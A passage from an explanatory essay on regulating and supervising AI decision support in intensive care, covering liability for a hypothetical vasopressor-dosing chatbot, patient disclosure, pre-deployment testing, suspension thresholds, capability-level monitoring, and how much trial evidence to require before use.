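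The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the vasopressor chatbot would probably be a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes the Commission's proposal, which also matters in Northern Ireland because EU device law still applies there.

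### Who is liable?

If a chatbot recommends 0.5 micrograms of norepinephrine per kg per minute for a patient who needs 0.05, and the doctor orders it, the doctor may be liable because a careful doctor would probably have noticed the tenfold error. De Lazzaro and colleagues explain that under Italian law, doctors who use AI must also check whether its advice is reliable and suits the patient. The hospital may share liability if it supervised the software badly, and so may the manufacturer if the software's design or training was defective. New EU product liability rules explicitly cover software and are due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

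A doctor who overrides good advice can also be liable. De Lazzaro and colleagues write that refusing to use a validated tool without justification may be negligent. Doctors can usually defend refusing now, because there is little evidence that AI suggestions improve outcomes in the ICU. If a trial showed that the chatbot's doses saved lives, a doctor would need a good reason to ignore them.

The patient's family would also have to show that the advice would have made a difference. In the invented figures used earlier to plan a trial, correcting an error saved half the patients. A court that asks whether the patient would "more likely than not" have survived needs a chance above 50%, so that figure alone wouldn't be enough.

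US malpractice law varies by state, but courts generally judge doctors by whether they acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. The FDA assumes that a clinician has too little time to review the basis for urgent advice, yet a court may blame the clinician for not reviewing it properly. Hospitals should account for this conflict in their policies, because a rule that the doctor is always responsible doesn't protect patients if the doctor has only 30 seconds to check a dose.

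Recording overridden advice could also make some doctors afraid to reject suggestions they doubt. If the patient dies, a recorded rejection will look bad in hindsight, even if it was reasonable. Recording a brief reason, such as "lungs already wet", would help to protect a doctor who made a sensible choice.

### When should patients be told?

The invented patient is too confused to discuss how her doctors use AI. In intensive care, patients often consent later, or a relative consents for them. De Lazzaro and colleagues recommend that hospitals prepare clear information about their use of AI. A family can't practically approve each hourly suggestion, so a general explanation soon after admission is more realistic.

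The law doesn't always require even that. Under the AI Act, organisations must tell people when they use high-risk AI to help make decisions about them. But this duty covers only a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not ICU treatment advice. A Texas law passed in 2025 does require providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, though in an emergency they can do so as soon as reasonably possible.

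In some situations, clinicians should talk to the family about the AI's role, whatever the law requires. If an AI's estimate of survival influences a discussion about ending life support, the family should know where the estimate came from and how uncertain it is. They should also know if the patient is in a trial of the AI, or if its advice contributed to harm.

### How a hospital can introduce and supervise a system

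Before the vasopressor chatbot advises anyone, the hospital should run it in silent mode on its own patients. Pharmacists and senior doctors can then look for dangerous doses and find out what caused them. For example, the chatbot might misread an infusion rate because this hospital records norepinephrine in mL per hour instead of micrograms per kg per minute, an error that a test at another hospital could easily miss.

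Yeh, Shih and colleagues validated their framework for evaluating this kind of system through a consensus of experts from several countries (*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, 2026). That consensus is a good basis for deciding what to check, but it doesn't show that patients do better in hospitals that use the framework.

The hospital should also name someone who can switch the chatbot off at any time. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospital leaders decide in advance who will investigate a fall in performance and who must be told when a model goes offline. Staff must still be able to work without the chatbot, so Kellogg and colleagues want professionals to regularly practise important tasks without AI.

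Once the chatbot is live, the hospital needs a log of its suggestions and what clinicians did with them. The hospital can't rely on staff to report problems. At the hospital Yuksel studied, users gave less feedback once the assistant became part of ordinary work.

The hospital should also set thresholds for suspending the chatbot before anything goes wrong. One tenfold overdose that reaches a clinician might be enough. For less obvious errors, reviewers could check a random 100 suggestions each month. If 4.2% are normally unsafe, as with the red alerts in Kenya, they will find about four. At that rate, they would find ten or more by chance about once in 90 months, so ten is a reasonable threshold. But if the error rate doubled, they would find ten or more in only about one month in three. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but would also cause more unnecessary suspensions.

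Hospitals need to check a chatbot again after its model is updated, which the supplier may do without telling them. Kellogg and colleagues suggest keeping a database of example inputs. The hospital could run these through the chatbot after each known update, and also at regular intervals in case the supplier has made an unannounced one. A sudden change in response time can also be a sign of an unannounced update.

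### Monitoring what a language model can do

Hospitals usually monitor each AI system for one task, such as predicting sepsis. This suits older models, which developers trained for a single task on a particular group of patients. These models tend to become less accurate as patients and treatments change. But a hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks, and developers did not train it on a defined group of patients for any of them.

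Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring shared capabilities, such as summarising records or answering clinical questions, across all the tasks that depend on them. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from conversations and draft discharge instructions. The model occasionally omits information in each task, but the hospital sees the pattern only when it combines the reports. The omissions happen when the input is too long, so shortening the input fixes all three tasks.

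Combining reports can reveal a rise in errors that is hard to detect in any single report. As an invented example, suppose three tasks each normally have 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, and this month the counts are 14, 15 and 14. Each increase could easily be chance. But the total is 43 errors where the hospital would expect 30, and a total that high would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

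A second language model would screen the outputs to keep the work manageable, and people would review the ones it flags. That second model also needs checking, since it may miss the same errors. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses need their own oversight, and a vasopressor chatbot probably belongs in that group even if a doctor approves each dose. Their proposal is sensible, but they don't test whether it catches more errors.

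None of this helps with chatbots that doctors use privately. Kellogg and colleagues suggest rewarding staff who report the AI tools they have set up themselves, and helping them integrate those tools into the record system. This seems more promising than a ban. A doctor who finds a chatbot useful will be tempted to ignore a ban, and then has a reason to hide any mistakes the chatbot causes.

### Why a successful warning can look less accurate

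An alert can look less accurate because doctors act on it and save the patients it flags. A hospital that monitors accuracy might then withdraw an alert that works. In the invented example below, the alert flags 100 of 1,000 patients.

| | Alert hidden | Alert shown and effective | Alert shown but flagging the wrong patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
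| All deaths | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Share of flagged patients who die | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of deaths that were flagged | 40% | 25% | 20% |

In the middle column, doctors respond to the alert and save half of the flagged patients who would have died. In the last column, the model has become worse and its alerts help no one. Both accuracy measures fall in both columns. If the hospital had decided to withdraw the alert when fewer than 30% of flagged patients died, it would shut down the system in the middle column, which was saving 20 lives per 1,000 patients.

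Retraining the model on the new records could also do harm, as in the earlier ECMO example. Because flagged patients now die half as often, the model might stop flagging some of them, who would then lose the extra care that had been saving them.

The total number of deaths distinguishes the two cases in the table, but in a real hospital it also changes for other reasons. A more reliable check is to keep hiding the alert for a small, randomly chosen group of patients. If 40% of flagged patients in that group still die, the model is as accurate as before. Where hiding a warning would be unethical, clinicians who don't know which patients survived can review a sample of flagged patients and judge whether each was in danger at the time.

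### How much evidence should come before use?

Neither the FDA's four-part test nor the AI Act requires proof that software reduces deaths. Requiring such proof for every ICU suggestion would delay useful tools for years. In the earlier example, a trial needed about 141,000 patients in each group to detect the benefit of a tool that saved 4.2 lives per 1,000. But even an alert that seems harmless can do harm, as the kidney alert may have done at two hospitals.

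Whether to wait depends mostly on how likely the tool is to do harm. Suppose a health system with 100,000 ICU admissions a year has three options for the next ten years. It can give the tool to everyone now and never test it, give it to a randomly chosen half of patients for three years, or give it to nobody until a three-year trial elsewhere has finished. After either trial, the system uses the tool only if the tool works. If the tool helps, it saves 4.2 lives per 1,000 patients, and if it harms, it causes 5 extra deaths per 1,000. The table shows the average number of lives saved under two sets of assumptions, if the trials always correctly show whether the tool works.

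| Option | 50% chance that it helps, 20% that it harms | 80% chance that it helps, 5% that it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now, no trial | 1,100 | 3,110 |
| Random half for three years, then decide | 1,635 | 2,820 |
| Nobody until a trial elsewhere finishes | 1,470 | 2,350 |

When harm is fairly likely, the randomised rollout saves the most lives. It would still save about 1,340 even if the trial missed a real benefit one time in five and the health system then dropped the tool. When harm is unlikely, giving the tool to everyone at once is best, because the trial withholds a probable benefit from half of the patients for three years. Waiting for a trial elsewhere is worse than the randomised rollout in both columns, although it protects the system's own patients if the tool turns out to be harmful.

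These figures leave out two complications. Many doctors will consult general chatbots on their own while hospitals wait, which makes waiting more harmful. The model may also change several times in ten years, which makes a trial of the first version less valuable unless the hospital keeps randomising.

The evidence required should depend on how much harm a wrong suggestion could do and whether a clinician has time to catch it. A reminder that a patient is allergic to a drug needs little more than a silent test and good monitoring. A wrong vasopressor dose can kill within minutes, so hospitals should introduce dosing advice for these drugs through a randomised rollout, with strict limits on the doses it can recommend. A hospital that can't take part in such a rollout could start with slower decisions, such as whether an antibiotic still suits the patient's latest culture results.
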